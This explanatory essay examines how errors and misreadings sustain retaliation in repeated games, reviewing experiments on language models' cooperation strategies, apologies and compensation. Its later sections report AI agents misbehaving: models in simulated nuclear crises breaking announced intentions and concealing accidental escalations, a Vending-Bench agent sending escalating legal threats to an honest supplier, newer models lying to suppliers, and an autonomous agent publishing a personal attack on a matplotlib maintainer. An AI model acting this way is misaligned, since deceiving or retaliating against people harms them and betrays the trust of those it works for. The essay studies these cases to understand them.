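This differs from the retaliation cycle between two tit-for-tat players, where a single misreading makes them take turns punishing each other but the punishments never get harsher. Random errors in judging force would sometimes reduce it and sometimes increase it, but a constant bias always increases it, so players would have to return less than seems fair to keep the force from rising. The experiment tested only physical force, so it does not establish that people misjudge insults, sanctions or lost favours by a similar amount.

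### What these games can show about real disputes

In a laboratory experiment, unlike in a real quarrel, the experimenters know what each player meant to do and control how often errors occur. They can therefore show that errors reduce cooperation, and that a generous partner can prevent some of the loss, without relying on either player's account.

But participants in most of these experiments were also told that errors would happen. Van Lange and colleagues gave this warning because they expected people to blame their partner for any shortfall otherwise. People in real disputes rarely get such a warning and may not suspect a misreading. The Harvard players' patience is therefore probably closer to the best case than to the typical one.

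The stakes were also low. The Harvard players in the first experiment earned $22 on average, and the Amsterdam participants played for hypothetical money that they believed would improve their chances in a prize draw. Higher stakes might make people more careful about retaliating, or less willing to risk being exploited again, but these experiments can't show which.

Anonymity also removes influences that can encourage either forgiveness or retaliation. People who know each other can use years of past behaviour to judge whether an act was out of character, and can ask about it. They can also hold old grudges or feel they have to retaliate because others are watching. Van Lange and colleagues warn that generosity may be risky between groups, which tend to compete more than individuals do.

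Another limit of the Amsterdam studies is that the programmed partners never got angry, lost trust or changed their rule. The studies therefore show how people respond to a partner that is already generous, but not whether two people in the middle of a feud would become generous.

The exact percentages are unlikely to carry over to other settings, because they vary even between laboratories. Without messages, and with a benefit twice the cost, the Nottingham players cooperated in 47% of first rounds. The Harvard players cooperated in 75%, with the same error rate, chance of another round and ratio of benefit to cost. The Harvard figure covers only the last four games of each session, which may explain some of the gap, but a difference that large is a reason to rely more on the direction of these effects than on their size.

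## How do language models respond to defection and error in repeated games?

The Harvard players let many first defections pass because they knew that moves could go wrong. Researchers have tested large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in similar games, but most of these experiments contain no errors. The models face a defection that their partner chose or that the experimenter reported, so the results show how readily a model punishes. To find out what happens when the punished partner is innocent, researchers have to add errors or work out what a model's rule would do after one.

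### The rules models follow

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, asked models for their next move in every situation a memory-one strategy has to cover. The prompt called the two moves L and R, gave Axelrod's payoffs and reported what both players had done in the previous round. They asked each model 50 times per situation and used the share of cooperative answers as its probability of cooperating in that situation.

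All five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation. After being exploited, four never cooperated, and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 13 times out of 50. The models differed more after exploiting their partner and after mutual defection, and their choices in those two situations largely determine how long the effects of an error last.

Suppose Ann and Ben both follow Claude Sonnet 4's rule, (1, 0, 1, 1), and Ann defects by accident. In the next round she cooperates and Ben defects, because she has just exploited him. Then they swap roles. Two tit-for-tat players fall into the same retaliation cycle, but it is harder for them to leave. If another slip produces mutual defection, tit-for-tat players keep defecting, while players with Claude's rule both cooperate in the next round. Under Claude's rule, any single slip is enough to start the cycle or end it, so mutual cooperation and alternation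 last equally long on average. Each player therefore earns about (3 + 2.5)/2 = 2.75 points a round when slips are rare, compared with 2.25 under tit-for-tat.

If the errors are misreadings, the average payoff is about 2.67. A player following this rule always cooperates after defecting, whatever it sees, so a cycle can end only when the other player misreads a move. Cycles then last twice as long as periods of mutual cooperation.

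GPT-4o's rule is grim trigger, (1, 0, 0, 0), so one accidental defection leads to lasting mutual defection.

The table extends this arithmetic to all five models. The rules come from Pal and colleagues' counts. The other columns are calculated from those rules rather than measured in experiments, and assume that a model would keep to its rule when errors occur. The third column counts rounds from the slip until mutual cooperation returns, assuming no further errors. The last column gives a constant defector's average, also without errors.

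| Model | Rule | Rounds to recover | Points each earns, 1% execution errors | Constant defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | (1, 0.26, 0.98, 0.56) | 3.9 | 2.96 | 2.72 |
| GPT-5 | (1, 0, 0.54, 1) | 3.2 | 2.94 | 3.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | (1, 0, 0.02, 0.42) | 9.5 | 2.78 | 2.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | (1, 0, 1, 1) | Never | 2.74 | 3.00 |
| GPT-4o | (1, 0, 0, 0) | Never | 1.04 | 1.00 |

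Llama's rule recovers because it sometimes forgives. GPT-5's rule recovers through mutual defection. A player that has just exploited its partner defects again 46% of the time, which produces mutual defection, and then both cooperate. Win-stay, lose-shift recovers the same way. Gemini's rule also leads to mutual defection, but it then cooperates only 42% of the time, so the two players usually fail to return to cooperation together.

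The rules that Claude and GPT-5 follow allow recovery from errors, but they also let a constant defector earn as much as mutual cooperation would. Pal and colleagues point out that Claude's rule is no longer an equilibrium once the game has any chance of ending, since a defector collects 5 points first and 1 point second. Claude gave the same answers even when the prompt gave the game a one-half chance of ending after each round. GPT-5 became less willing to cooperate after a defection as the expected game got shorter, which is the correct response in theory.

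A player can do worse against a different rule than against a copy of its own. If one player follows Claude's rule and the other GPT-4o's, a slip by either leaves GPT-4o's rule defecting in every round, while Claude's alternates between cooperation and defection. GPT-4o's rule then averages 3 points a round and Claude's half a point, until another slip happens to restore mutual cooperation.

Pal and colleagues also ran tournaments between the rules, and Claude's won 12 of 15 when each rule also played a copy of itself. But those tournaments added no errors, and nearly all the rules start by cooperating and continue to do so, so they had few defections to recover from. Direct games between the models had the same limitation. Every model cooperated for all ten rounds, except that GPT-5 defected in the last round when it knew which round was last.

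### How stable are these rules?

Adding a single sentence to the prompt could completely change a model's rule. With "Maximize your own number of points", Claude and GPT-4o defected after every defection, and Claude defected even after mutual cooperation. With "Think about fair outcomes", Gemini forgave 48 of 50 exploitations, but Claude and Llama still forgave none. Telling Llama that the game had some chance of ending removed the forgiveness it showed without that sentence.

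Showing the models two past rounds instead of one also changed their answers. GPT-5 was now willing to cooperate after being exploited if it had exploited the partner in the round before, much as a contrite player accepts punishment. Claude became harsher, defecting even after mutual cooperation if the partner had exploited it in the round before that. Under its one-round rule, a retaliation cycle between two copies of Claude ends when one cooperates by mistake, but this harsher response would undo that.

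None of these prompts mentioned that moves could go wrong, and an older result suggests that this matters. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had models play ten-round games against one another, simple strategies and people. According to Pal and colleagues, GPT-4 never cooperated again after the other player defected once, but became willing to resume when the prompt said that the other player could make mistakes. A model that knows about noise may therefore have shorter recovery times than those above.

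Unconditional cooperation would be no better. Pal and colleagues also describe experiments by Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, in which models played 100 rounds against a partner that cooperated at random. Llama 3 behaved much like grim trigger. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 kept cooperating with partners that cooperated less than 30% of the time, so they would have forgiven accidental defections only because they forgave almost all defections.

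Repetition affects what models do. *CoopEval*, which tests ways to sustain cooperation between models, found that recent models consistently defect in social dilemmas they play only once.

### What happens when researchers add errors

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated a 2025 experiment by Willis and colleagues with newer models, testing the models' strategies with execution errors. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in plain language, then turned them into computer programs. The programs, rather than the models, chose the moves in matches of 1,000 rounds with Axelrod's payoffs. In the noisy version, each intended move had a 10% chance of being switched to its opposite.

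Zúñiga Bolívar then used the scores in a simulation of evolution. Each of 12 agents had one of the three attitudes and drew a strategy with that attitude for every match. Agents with higher scores were more likely to be copied, and each run ended when all 12 shared an attitude. The simulation ran 500 times for each condition, starting with either four agents of each attitude or eight aggressive agents and two of each other attitude.

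The table shows how often the population ended up entirely aggressive when the models wrote strategies from a direct description of the game. The last two models are from Willis and colleagues' experiment. If attitudes made no difference to scores, this would happen 33% of the time from an even start and 67% of the time from an aggressive majority.

| Model that wrote the strategies | Even start, no errors | Even start, 10% errors | Aggressive majority, no errors | Aggressive majority, 10% errors |
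|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |

For all four newer models, errors made aggressive outcomes more common from an even start. The same happened when the models wrote strategies for a disguised version of the game, such as a trade negotiation, and when they criticised and rewrote their first attempts.

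Most of the noisy results are closer to the chance figures than the error-free results are. This suggests that noise mainly removes the advantage of cooperative strategies rather than giving aggressive ones a large advantage. When each player errs 10% of the time, mutual cooperation lasts only about five rounds before someone defects by mistake. Strategies that retaliate against every defection then spend much of a 1,000-round match punishing each other, as two tit-for-tat players do. Zúñiga Bolívar likewise expects any strategy that relies on clean signals of cooperation to be somewhat sensitive to noise.

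It is unclear whether newer models write strategies that are more robust to errors. Averaged over the three ways of prompting, errors reduced the share of cooperative outcomes by about 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Zúñiga Bolívar declines to call this an improvement. The difference is not statistically significant, and the figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes from a separate experiment that probably used only 100 runs per condition. The newer model also did worse on another measure. With the direct prompt, aggressive outcomes rose by 22 points for the newer model and by 11 for the older one.

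Comparisons between companies need similar care. Each model programmed its own strategies, so a poor result may reflect bad code rather than a bad strategy. The experiment also used only one set of 75 strategies for each model and style of prompt. Differences between models also appear with another method. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, compared 25 models in 38 games and found that they behaved similarly in competitive and coordination games but differed on cooperation, both between companies and between generations.

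Models can also introduce noise themselves. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) measured how often five models departed from whichever standard strategy their play most resembled. The rate ranged from about 7% of rounds for Grok 4.20 to 21% for GPT-5.4 Nano. If all of these departures were slips, a game between two copies of the same model would average about seven rounds between slips at the lowest rate and fewer than three at the highest. Some probably weren't slips, since a model may be following a consistent rule that isn't one of the standard strategies.

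### When models remember more

A model that sees only the last round cannot respond to older defections, but a deployed agent may have its whole history with a partner in its prompt. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how many past rounds the players could see, from none to 80. Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds and were told in the prompt that another round was very likely. The experiment covered seven models and four games, including the prisoner's dilemma.

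Longer records of past rounds reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the other ten, cooperation stayed at 95% or more throughout. In one of the largest declines, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it was shown two past rounds and in 21% when it was shown 80.

The process Liu and colleagues describe resembles a retaliation cycle. A stray defection provokes a defensive one, and when the record is long, both stay in the prompt for many rounds. As defections accumulate in the prompt, further defection becomes more likely. With a memory of two rounds, the same two defections would soon drop out.

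Liu and colleagues tested part of this account by replacing the visible history with an invented record of cooperation of the same length. Cooperation recovered substantially, so the contents of the real history had reduced it, not just the length. But they did not add any errors, and the defections in the real history came from the models themselves, so the experiment doesn't establish that isolated accidents started the decline. Results varied much more between runs when the history was long, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout. That would fit a process in which a few early moves determine the outcome, although each condition had only three runs.

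Having the models reason before each move often made the decline worse. Where cooperation survived, their written reasoning dealt more with future rounds and less with past behaviour and risk. Liu and colleagues then trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of forward-looking reasoning from one game. With 80 rounds in view, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across that game and three others it had not been trained on. But 98% of the training examples ended in a cooperative move, so the model may have learned to cooperate rather than to look ahead.

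Long memory is not harmful in itself. CAPRI and the Derived Belief Strategy both use earlier rounds to interpret a defection. A record of 70 friendly rounds and one hostile one is good evidence that the hostile one was an accident, but to recognize this, a player has to weigh the defection against the rest of the record. The models in which cooperation collapsed seem to have given old defections too much weight.

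### When the partner is a person

Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, brought 234 people into laboratories to play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas each. Most played against GPT-5.2 and knew their partner was an AI. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing. The game displayed every move correctly, so any defection was deliberate.

Without conversation, people cooperated with the model in 49% of rounds. A single chat before the game raised that to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it to 85%. When they chatted before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the model than other participants did with a human partner, but the gap was no longer statistically significant in the last three games.

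The effect of chat is large, but its exact size is uncertain because the groups played at different universities. The two groups that chatted with the model played at Lancaster, while the group that played it without chat and the group with human partners played at Birmingham. Anwar and Georgalos expect students at the two universities to behave alike.

GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least nine games out of ten. When cooperation broke down, the person had nearly always defected first:

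| | No chat | Chat before the game | Chat before every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which cooperation broke down | 64% | 27% | 32% |
| Breakdowns in which the person defected first | 99.6% | 82% | 95% |

In the games without chat, the model almost always punished a person who defected. Its punishment lasted 2.4 rounds on average and often continued until the game ended, while people punished for between 0.5 and 1.5 rounds on average. Anwar and Georgalos take this as a sign that the model is unforgiving, in line with what Akata and colleagues had found for GPT-4.

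The comparison is inconclusive because the two sides were responding to different partners. Without chat, about 40% of the people appear to have defected constantly, and tit-for-tat also punishes a constant defector until the end. Tit-for-tat described about 90% of the model's play in those games. A stricter test would look only at cases where the person returned to cooperation and measure how long the model took to follow.

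With chat before every round, people were more likely to cooperate unconditionally with the model and to reciprocate with a human. That estimate is also shaky, because unconditional cooperators and reciprocators look alike until someone defects, and fewer than one round in six in those games followed a defection.

People and the model kept the plans for conditional cooperation they stated in chat at least 94% of the time, but carried out their threats to punish in only half of the cases where the partner then defected. Anwar and Georgalos adapted their design from an earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler, in which human pairs received signals that were wrong 10% of the time and repeated chat raised cooperation more than a single chat did. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, the signals were accurate and the partner rarely defected first, so later conversations had few misunderstandings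 to clear up.

### Who apologises, and does it work?

The Nottingham players could claim that a defection had been an accident, but this helped only when cooperation was valuable enough. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) gave newer language models a similar chance to repair a relationship. The prompt told two copies of a model how they had supposedly just played. Each copy decided whether to apologise, wrote a short message, read the other's message and chose a move for the next round.

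The experimenters assigned the first moves, although the prompt described them as choices. A model could therefore apologise for a defection it had not chosen, but could not explain that the defection was accidental.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apologised almost every time they had defected, whether or not the partner had defected too, and rarely otherwise. Mistral Large 3 apologised about as often after being exploited as after exploiting its partner. Claude Opus 4.8 fell in between, and under one set of payoffs it apologised after mutual cooperation. Claude was the most sensitive to earlier apologies. After a one-sided defection, it apologised about 70% of the time if both players had apologised in the previous round, but only 23% if Claude alone had.

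The next table shows how often each player cooperated after an apology. In the first two columns, the apologising player had exploited a cooperative partner, so the second column shows how often the wronged partner accepted the apology.

| Model | One-sided defection: apologiser cooperates | One-sided defection: wronged partner cooperates | Mutual defection: apologiser cooperates | Mutual defection: partner cooperates |
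|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 79% | 87% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 49% | 50% |

After apologising for a defection, GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always cooperated. The partners they had wronged, which were copies of the same model, cooperated much less reliably. When both players had defected, both usually apologised, and they almost always returned to mutual cooperation.

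In Gemini's results, the wronged partner's defection after a one-sided defection could be a single punishment that a contrite offender accepts before cooperation resumes, or it could be the start of a retaliation cycle. The next round would show which, but the experiment stopped after one move.

After defecting on a cooperative partner, Claude cooperated 73% of the time if it had apologised and 41% if it had not. After mutual defection, Mistral cooperated less often with an apology (49%) than without one (94%). These figures don't show that apologising caused either result, because the models chose when to apologise.

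### Paying for the damage

In a second experiment, a model that apologised could also compensate its partner. The payoffs were penalty points, and the model could take over some of its partner's points. Each model faced 30 cases in which it had exploited a cooperative partner.

| Model | Paid compensation | Mutual cooperation followed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
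| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 29 of 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3 of 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 8 of 8 |

Gemini's results are the clearest hint that payment can matter. In the 22 cases where it apologised without paying, it always cooperated afterwards, but its partner defected in 18 of them. When it paid, its partner always cooperated. With Claude, mutual cooperation was less common after payment. It followed 9 of the 16 apologies Claude made without paying, but only 3 of the 14 it made with payment.

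Larger payments did not reliably bring better results either. Mistral gave an average of 3.5 points and Claude 3.7, not far below GPT-5.5's 4.4, but their results were far worse. Ufeoshi and colleagues did not assign payments at random, so the cases in which a model paid may have differed in other ways. The payments were also a weak sacrifice, because they changed the penalties reported in the prompt but nothing later in the experiment depended on those totals.

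A partner can also make amends through its next move. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes a test in which the researchers controlled one player's moves in a game with payoffs like those of two firms choosing how much to produce. They had that player overproduce at the other's expense in one round, and the model raised its own output to 5 units. In the next round they cut that player's output to 2.5, below the cooperative equal share of 3.75, and the model immediately returned to 3.75. This was a single demonstration, and it involved a deliberate defection with no false signal.

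Some of the failed apologies in Ufeoshi and colleagues' experiments probably came from confusion about the game. The prompts called defection Option A and cooperation Option B, and Claude and Mistral sometimes proposed that both players choose Option A to cooperate. In the second experiment, Claude apologised 13 times after cooperating in the previous round, and mutual defection followed every time. Mistral apologised in all 30 cases after being exploited, recommended Option A and then chose it. Its partner chose Option B in 21 of those cases. A partner who reads a friendly message and then sees a defection cannot easily tell whether the sender was confused or broke a promise.

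## What happens when an AI agent takes innocent conduct for hostility?

A language model playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma can do nothing worse to its partner than defect. Agents that send e-mails, publish posts or command simulated armies have more ways to punish. In three cases from 2025 and 2026, such agents treated an innocent act as hostile, but the error arose differently each time. In a series of simulated nuclear crises, the game software sometimes carried out a harsher move than the player had chosen. In a simulated vending business, an agent concluded that a supplier had cheated it, although the goods were on their way. On a real software project, an agent knew that a maintainer had rejected its code but misjudged his reasons.

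### Accidents in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced a non-binding intention and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Neither side saw the other's announcement or action until both had chosen.

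The innocent acts were accidents. Whenever a side chose nuclear signalling or anything harsher, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the computer would move the action one to three steps up the scale. The side that had the accident learned of it, but its opponent saw only the harsher action. Because these were execution errors, the side responsible knew enough to be contrite.

Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games and affected 46 moves, about 7% of all moves. The side cast as the aggressor made 34 of those 46, which Payne attributes to that side making more nuclear-level moves. No accident made a move milder. Errors that only escalate can start a conflict but cannot end one, as when tit-for-tat players sometimes mistake cooperation for defection but never the reverse.

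The two worst accidents happened to GPT-5.2. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and, in another, tactical strikes that it described as strictly limited to military targets. The computer turned both into all-out attacks on the opponent's capital and cities. Each attack ended the game before the opponent could retaliate or GPT-5.2 could explain.

After other accidents, the models had time to explain, because each side issued a public statement every turn. The prompts invited them to consider disclosing an accident, but no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended. Their private reasoning suggests that they sometimes chose not to. GPT-5.2 wrote that an accident might make it look willing to escalate unpredictably, and Gemini planned to use the same impression to secure the territory it had gained.

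The models did not make amends through their actions either. Eight of the 30 options involved conceding something, and no model chose one in any game. The mildest move they made, a return to pre-crisis positions, accounted for 6.9% of choices.

Payne reports that opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 said Claude had a "consistent escalation bias". After another, Gemini wrote that Claude had gone beyond its stated intentions in four of the last five turns. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to attribute others' actions to their character when circumstances caused them.

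But the models had good reason to be suspicious, because deliberate deception was common. Payne's figures imply that roughly 105 of about 650 moves went well beyond what the player had announced. At most 46 of those could have been accidents, so a sudden escalation was more likely to be deliberate than accidental. Claude was especially unreliable, exceeding its announcements in 60% to 70% of its moves at the higher levels. Even at the highest accident rate, four or more accidents in five turns would happen only about once in 450 times, so Gemini was almost certainly right that Claude had been breaking its word. The models made a narrower mistake in the assessments Payne quotes, where neither considered that the latest escalation might have been an accident.

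It is hard to tell how much the accidents contributed to the fighting. Only three games had no accidents, and an accident could happen only after a player had chosen a nuclear-level move, so games with many accidents were already escalating. Opponents backed down after 25% of nuclear-level actions, but that figure combines deliberate and accidental actions.

The rules also gave players little reason to own up. One side's territorial gain was the other's loss, and every game produced a winner, so players could not return to a shared payoff like the 3 points each that mutual cooperation earns in a prisoner's dilemma. In the Nottingham experiment, messages about intentions raised cooperation only when cooperating was valuable enough. An opponent in Payne's game might have taken an honest confession for a trick.

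Restraint sometimes brought restraint in return. In one game, Claude received intelligence that Gemini was about to launch a nuclear attack. It judged the intelligence too uncertain to act on and opened by pulling its forces back. A few turns later, it suggested that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for offensive ones. Gemini de-escalated in response. Claude then escalated gradually and won because Gemini had trusted it.

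### The supplier who had sent the goods

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) tested whether language models could run a simulated vending machine over a long period. The experiment dates from February 2025, and newer models have long since replaced the ones it used. The agent started with $500 and paid a daily fee of $2. It ordered goods by e-mail from suppliers whose replies were written by another language model, and it instructed a second program to stock the machine.

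Many runs failed because of the same misunderstanding. When an agent placed an order, it received a confirmation with an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, it assumed the goods had arrived and told the second program to stock the machine. But deliveries could arrive later in the day, and the second program then reported an error because there was nothing to stock. Backlund and Petersson point out that the agent could have solved the problem by waiting for the delivery e-mail or checking the inventory again later.

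In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It then e-mailed the supplier every day, threatening legal action. It first gave 30 days' notice, then kept shortening the deadline until it was one second. By then it was demanding $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50. It later raised its estimate of the damages to $54,520.50, about 200 times the value of the order.

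The supplier did nothing new to provoke these increases. Haiku was still paying the daily fee while the goods sat unsold, and it blamed the supplier for each day's loss. After 77 days it had sent a long series of accusations, each with a larger demand, all based on one premature check of the inventory.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet also accused someone of a crime, although on average it earned more than any other model in the test. In its shortest run, it too assumed that goods had arrived before they had, and it failed to stock the machine. It also believed that the business would fail after ten days without sales, when the actual condition was ten consecutive days of unpaid fees. Sonnet declared the business closed, then noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account. It wrote an e-mail addressed to the FBI, reporting the fee as an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". When prompted to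 continue, it refused, saying that the business was dead and only law enforcement could deal with the matter.

Other models made the same mistake about deliveries without accusing anyone of a crime. In its worst run, o3-mini looked for someone who could resolve the problem and was later unable to use its tools for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave up, claiming it had only a few dollars left when it still had about half its starting money.

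Gemini 2.0 Flash also gave up, but more than 800 messages later it reread an old delivery e-mail and noticed that the date was later than its attempt to stock the machine. It then stocked the machine and made some sales. This is the clearest evidence that a second look could correct the mistake.

Andon Labs, the company Backlund and Petersson founded, has continued to test newer models, and the faults it reports are different from accusing honest suppliers. Its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, from May 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 lost money to scam suppliers because it trusted them. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, published the next month, describes Claude Fable 5 lying to a supplier about a cheaper offer from a competitor. Claude Opus 5 also invented competing offers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It made price agreements with rival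 sellers and broke 11 truces, compared with two for the GPT model in the same test.

These results suggest that newer models are less prone to Haiku's mistake, but they aren't conclusive because the test has changed. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* notes that the new version includes adversarial suppliers and delayed deliveries. An accusation of fraud is now sometimes justified, and Opus 4.8's losses show that an agent can also be too slow to suspect fraud. A fair comparison with 2025 would count how often each model accuses honest suppliers.

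### A rejected change to matplotlib

The third case involved a real person, Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers of Matplotlib. Matplotlib is a widely used library for drawing charts in the Python programming language, and volunteers do much of the maintenance. In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change that would make part of the library faster. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people leave an agent working online with little supervision. Shambaugh closed the submission with a note that the task was meant for human contributors.

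The decision was routine. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project required a human to be involved in new code, to limit the burden on its volunteers. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) observed that the task also carried the label "Good first issue", which marks easy work for newcomers. Shambaugh had prepared it so that a beginner could learn from it, which took him longer than making the change himself would have.

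The agent understood what Shambaugh had done and the reason he gave, but decided that his real motive was different. Within two hours of submitting the code, it had searched his record and found that the project had accepted a 25% speed improvement from him, while the agent's own was 36%. It published a post attacking him as a hypocritical gatekeeper and linked to it from the closed submission. In a second post, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), it attributed his decision to "ego and insecurity", listed the first post under the heading "Counterattack" and drew the lesson "Fight back".

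The comparison of speeds was irrelevant because Shambaugh had not rejected the code for being too slow. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worth having, so they would not have accepted it from a human either.

The agent could have avoided the error by reading the discussion of the task or by asking, as Shambaugh told it in a restrained reply. He wrote that the agent's personal attacks would normally lead to an immediate ban, but that he would hold off. The agent then published an apology but, as Shambaugh notes, left the original attack online. Matplotlib's *Contributing guide*, in a version from June 2026, now explicitly bars agents from interacting with the project directly and warns that maintainers will close AI-generated submissions for beginners' tasks.

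Some people did not think the rejection was innocent. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to its post. One can reasonably argue that a project should judge code only on its quality. But the agent had no evidence that Shambaugh had applied the project's rule out of insecurity, even if the rule was unfair.

### Did a person tell the agent to attack?

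The agent's operator came forward anonymously after the story had spread. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* reports that the operator claims not to have asked for the attack or read it before publication. The operator calls the project a social experiment and has not explained why the agent kept running for six days afterwards.

By this account, the operator supervised the agent with replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. When it reported the hostile reaction to its post, the operator told it to act more professionally. The apology is therefore hard to interpret, since the agent may have been following this advice rather than recognising its own mistake.

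The operator also released the file that defined the agent's personality, which Shambaugh reproduces in full. It describes the agent as a "scientific programming God". The agent's instructions included "Don't stand down" and an order not to let humans or other AIs bully or intimidate it. It was also told not to be obnoxious, and nothing in the file mentions attacking anyone. Still, an agent with those instructions could easily treat a refusal as an attempt at intimidation. Nobody seems to know who wrote "Don't stand down". The agent could edit the file, and the operator does not know when the line first appeared.

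Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. Much of his evidence comes from the agent's activity on GitHub, where the project keeps its code. He found that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. The research and the long posts also appeared too quickly for a person to have produced them by hand.

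This is strong evidence against a human impostor, but much weaker evidence that the operator didn't order the post, since a single short message, "write a post about him", would have left the same record. The main evidence against such an order is that the operator denies it and that the agent attacked nobody else, which would be odd if the operator were looking for trouble. But an anonymous operator has an obvious reason to play down their part. Somebody also created a cryptocurrency named after the agent within hours of the story going viral. Profit from it could have been a motive, although Shambaugh thinks outsiders were probably responsible.

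His 75% estimate includes the possibility that the operator wrote the combative personality file and then left the agent to act on it, so it is also not the probability that the agent thought of fighting back on its own.

### How close do these cases come to a retaliation cycle?

The three cases share only some features of a retaliation cycle:

| | Nuclear crises | Vending-Bench supplier | Matplotlib |
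|---|---|---|---|
| Initial error | A move harsher than the player chose | A false belief about a delivery | A false belief about a motive |
| Did the error lead to punishment? | Unclear, because both sides were already escalating | Yes | Yes |
| Did the other party strike back? | Often, but perhaps not because of the accident | No | No, though he criticised the agent in public |
| Did each punishment answer the last? | Not shown | No, the agent kept punishing by itself | No, there was one attack |
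| Did the punishments get harsher? | Often | Yes | No |

None of these cases is a complete retaliation cycle like the one that traps two tit-for-tat players. In the nuclear crises, the two sides could retaliate against each other, but no clear chain of punishments leads back to an accident. In the other two cases, the misreading clearly came first, but the person or company under attack did not retaliate in kind. Haiku's own conduct was not tit-for-tat either, because it punished one supposed offence for months, increasingly harshly.

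A sceptic could go further and argue that the agents were confused, playing a part or following instructions rather than reciprocating. One way to test this is to check whether an agent's hostility depended on how the other party behaved. A reciprocal player returns to cooperation when its partner cooperates, whereas a confused or obedient one may stay hostile.

Haiku kept threatening its supplier, which had already done what it was supposed to do and so could not have ended the threats by cooperating. Even if Haiku had forgiven the supplier and dropped every accusation, it could still have gone bankrupt with the goods in storage. Sonnet seems to have been even more confused. It treated an ordinary fee as a crime and later declared that the laws of physics made its business impossible. Confusion explains why Haiku thought it had been wronged, but not why it responded by punishing, because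 other models held the same false belief about their deliveries and threatened nobody.

The roles given to Payne's players encouraged suspicion. The briefing for one side described the opposing leader as erratic, with a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk. The other side read that its opponent was obsessed with credibility and potentially dangerous when challenged. The game normally showed players their opponent's last five turns, but it kept major breaches of trust on record for ten turns or more. An accident that looked like a broken promise could therefore count against a player long after its honest moves had disappeared from the record.

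Payne answers a related criticism, that the Cold War setting steered the models, by pointing out that each model kept its own style whichever side it played. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. This shows that the briefings did not dictate what the models did, but not that the models would have taken accidents for aggression without a briefing that told them to expect it.

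The matplotlib agent's own words come closest to describing reciprocity. It presented its attack as a response to an injury and made its next steps depend on what the other side did. It planned to see whether Shambaugh "responds or doubles down", and to consider appealing to the other maintainers if the gatekeeping continued. But a language model can write such plans just because people write them in quarrels, and this agent's personality file had told it not to back down. A single incident isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. Someone would have to run the same agent many times, with and without that line in its file, and vary how the maintainer treated it.

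## How should an AI agent respond to apparent hostility?

Agents at work have more ways to respond to suspected hostility than players in the prisoner's dilemma, who can only cooperate or defect. Haiku could have checked its inventory again, and the matplotlib agent could have asked Shambaugh about the rule or moved on to another project. Tit-for-tat and its forgiving variants are more useful guides for such agents the more closely their situation resembles the repeated game.

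### Which parts of the game carry over?

AI agents face almost the same problem of misreading as other players. An agent sees a message or a log entry rather than the intention behind it, and the person who sent the message doesn't know how the agent has read it. Game theorists call this private monitoring, and the effects of errors are calculated the same way whoever the players are.

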